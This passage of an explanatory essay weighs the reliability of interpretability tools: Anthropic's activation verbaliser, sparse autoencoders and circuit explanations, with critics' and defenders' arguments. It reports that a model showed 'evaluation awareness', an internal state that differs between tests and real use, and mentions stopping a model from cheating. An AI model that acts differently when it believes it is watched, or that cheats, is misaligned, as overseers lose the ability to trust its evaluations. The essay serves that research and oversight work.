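The first stage of Anthropic's training is another reason for caution. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so Anthropic first trains it on summaries written by another Claude model. Anthropic tells that model to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. Later training rewards accurate reconstruction, but the verbaliser describes activations as thoughts partly because of this first stage.

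Šekrst and Geld think Anthropic's experiments show that some internal state differs between tests and real use. But that state might represent the artificial style of the prompts or the format of a benchmark, rather than a belief that someone is testing the model. Making the prompts more natural would weaken the state in either case. Even a human reading the transcript of the uranium purchase scenario would probably guess that it was invented.

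Similar doubts apply to older methods. A sparse autoencoder represents each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested the method in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by using it to detect concepts in difficult conditions, such as when data was scarce or mislabelled. It sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding it to a set of simple methods gave no consistent improvement. The same year, the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope reported that linear probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders, and made the method a lower priority in its research.

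*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), by Thomas Heap and colleagues, applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The resulting features scored about as well on standard automated tests of interpretability as features from trained models. Text has a lot of structure of its own, and random weights can preserve some of it. So a convincing label on a feature doesn't prove that the model learned the concept. A developer that reports such features could run the same analysis on a random network and publish both results.

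In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked whether a network's behaviour has only one explanation. They trained very small networks on logical functions, so that they could list every candidate explanation and check each one. One such function is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. Two different procedures compute it:

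- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues found that several different parts of a small network could reproduce its behaviour, that one part could fit several interpretations, and that several incompatible procedures could match the same network by the field's usual standards. They had access to every weight and activation, so deeper access couldn't have resolved the ambiguity. It is less clear whether the same holds to the same extent in large language models, because nobody can list every explanation for one of those. A large model has many more places where a spurious match could occur, but it also allows many more tests that could rule one out.

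### What the methods' defenders answer

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if it predicts what a model will do and lets people control it. An engineer who wants to stop a model from cheating can use either of two explanations if both lead to a fix that works. This argument is strongest inside a company, where engineers can test a fix. It helps less when a court or regulator has to decide whether a model knew that its answer was false, because two explanations that predict the same behaviour may imply different degrees of blame.

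Supporters of sparse autoencoders answer that the comparisons with probes test the wrong use, because a probe can find only what someone has already thought to look for. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Kenny Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are valuable for suggesting concepts nobody had thought of. Anthropic makes a similar case for verbalisers, which describe an activation without anyone first asking a question about it.

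Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also reply that they look for themes that recur across neighbouring positions instead of relying on single descriptions, because recurring claims were true more often, and that they try to confirm important findings with another method. They acknowledge that they could check whether recurring claims are more accurate only for claims about the text, because no one knows the correct answers for claims about the model's thinking. As an additional control for evaluation awareness, they included real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful content or attempts to defeat safeguards, which resemble safety tests in subject matter. Measured awareness stayed low there too, so the verbaliser isn't simply reacting to dangerous topics, though it could still be reacting to an artificial style.

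The researchers' best evidence comes from a case where they could check their interpretation of the activations against training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and before any plausible clue in the prompt. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" in the prompt didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers guessed that the training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. Anthropic could let an outsider check that finding by sharing the data files, and the outsider wouldn't need access to the weights or a view about what a model believes. Anthropic has no equivalent file that would let an outsider check the 6.5% figure.
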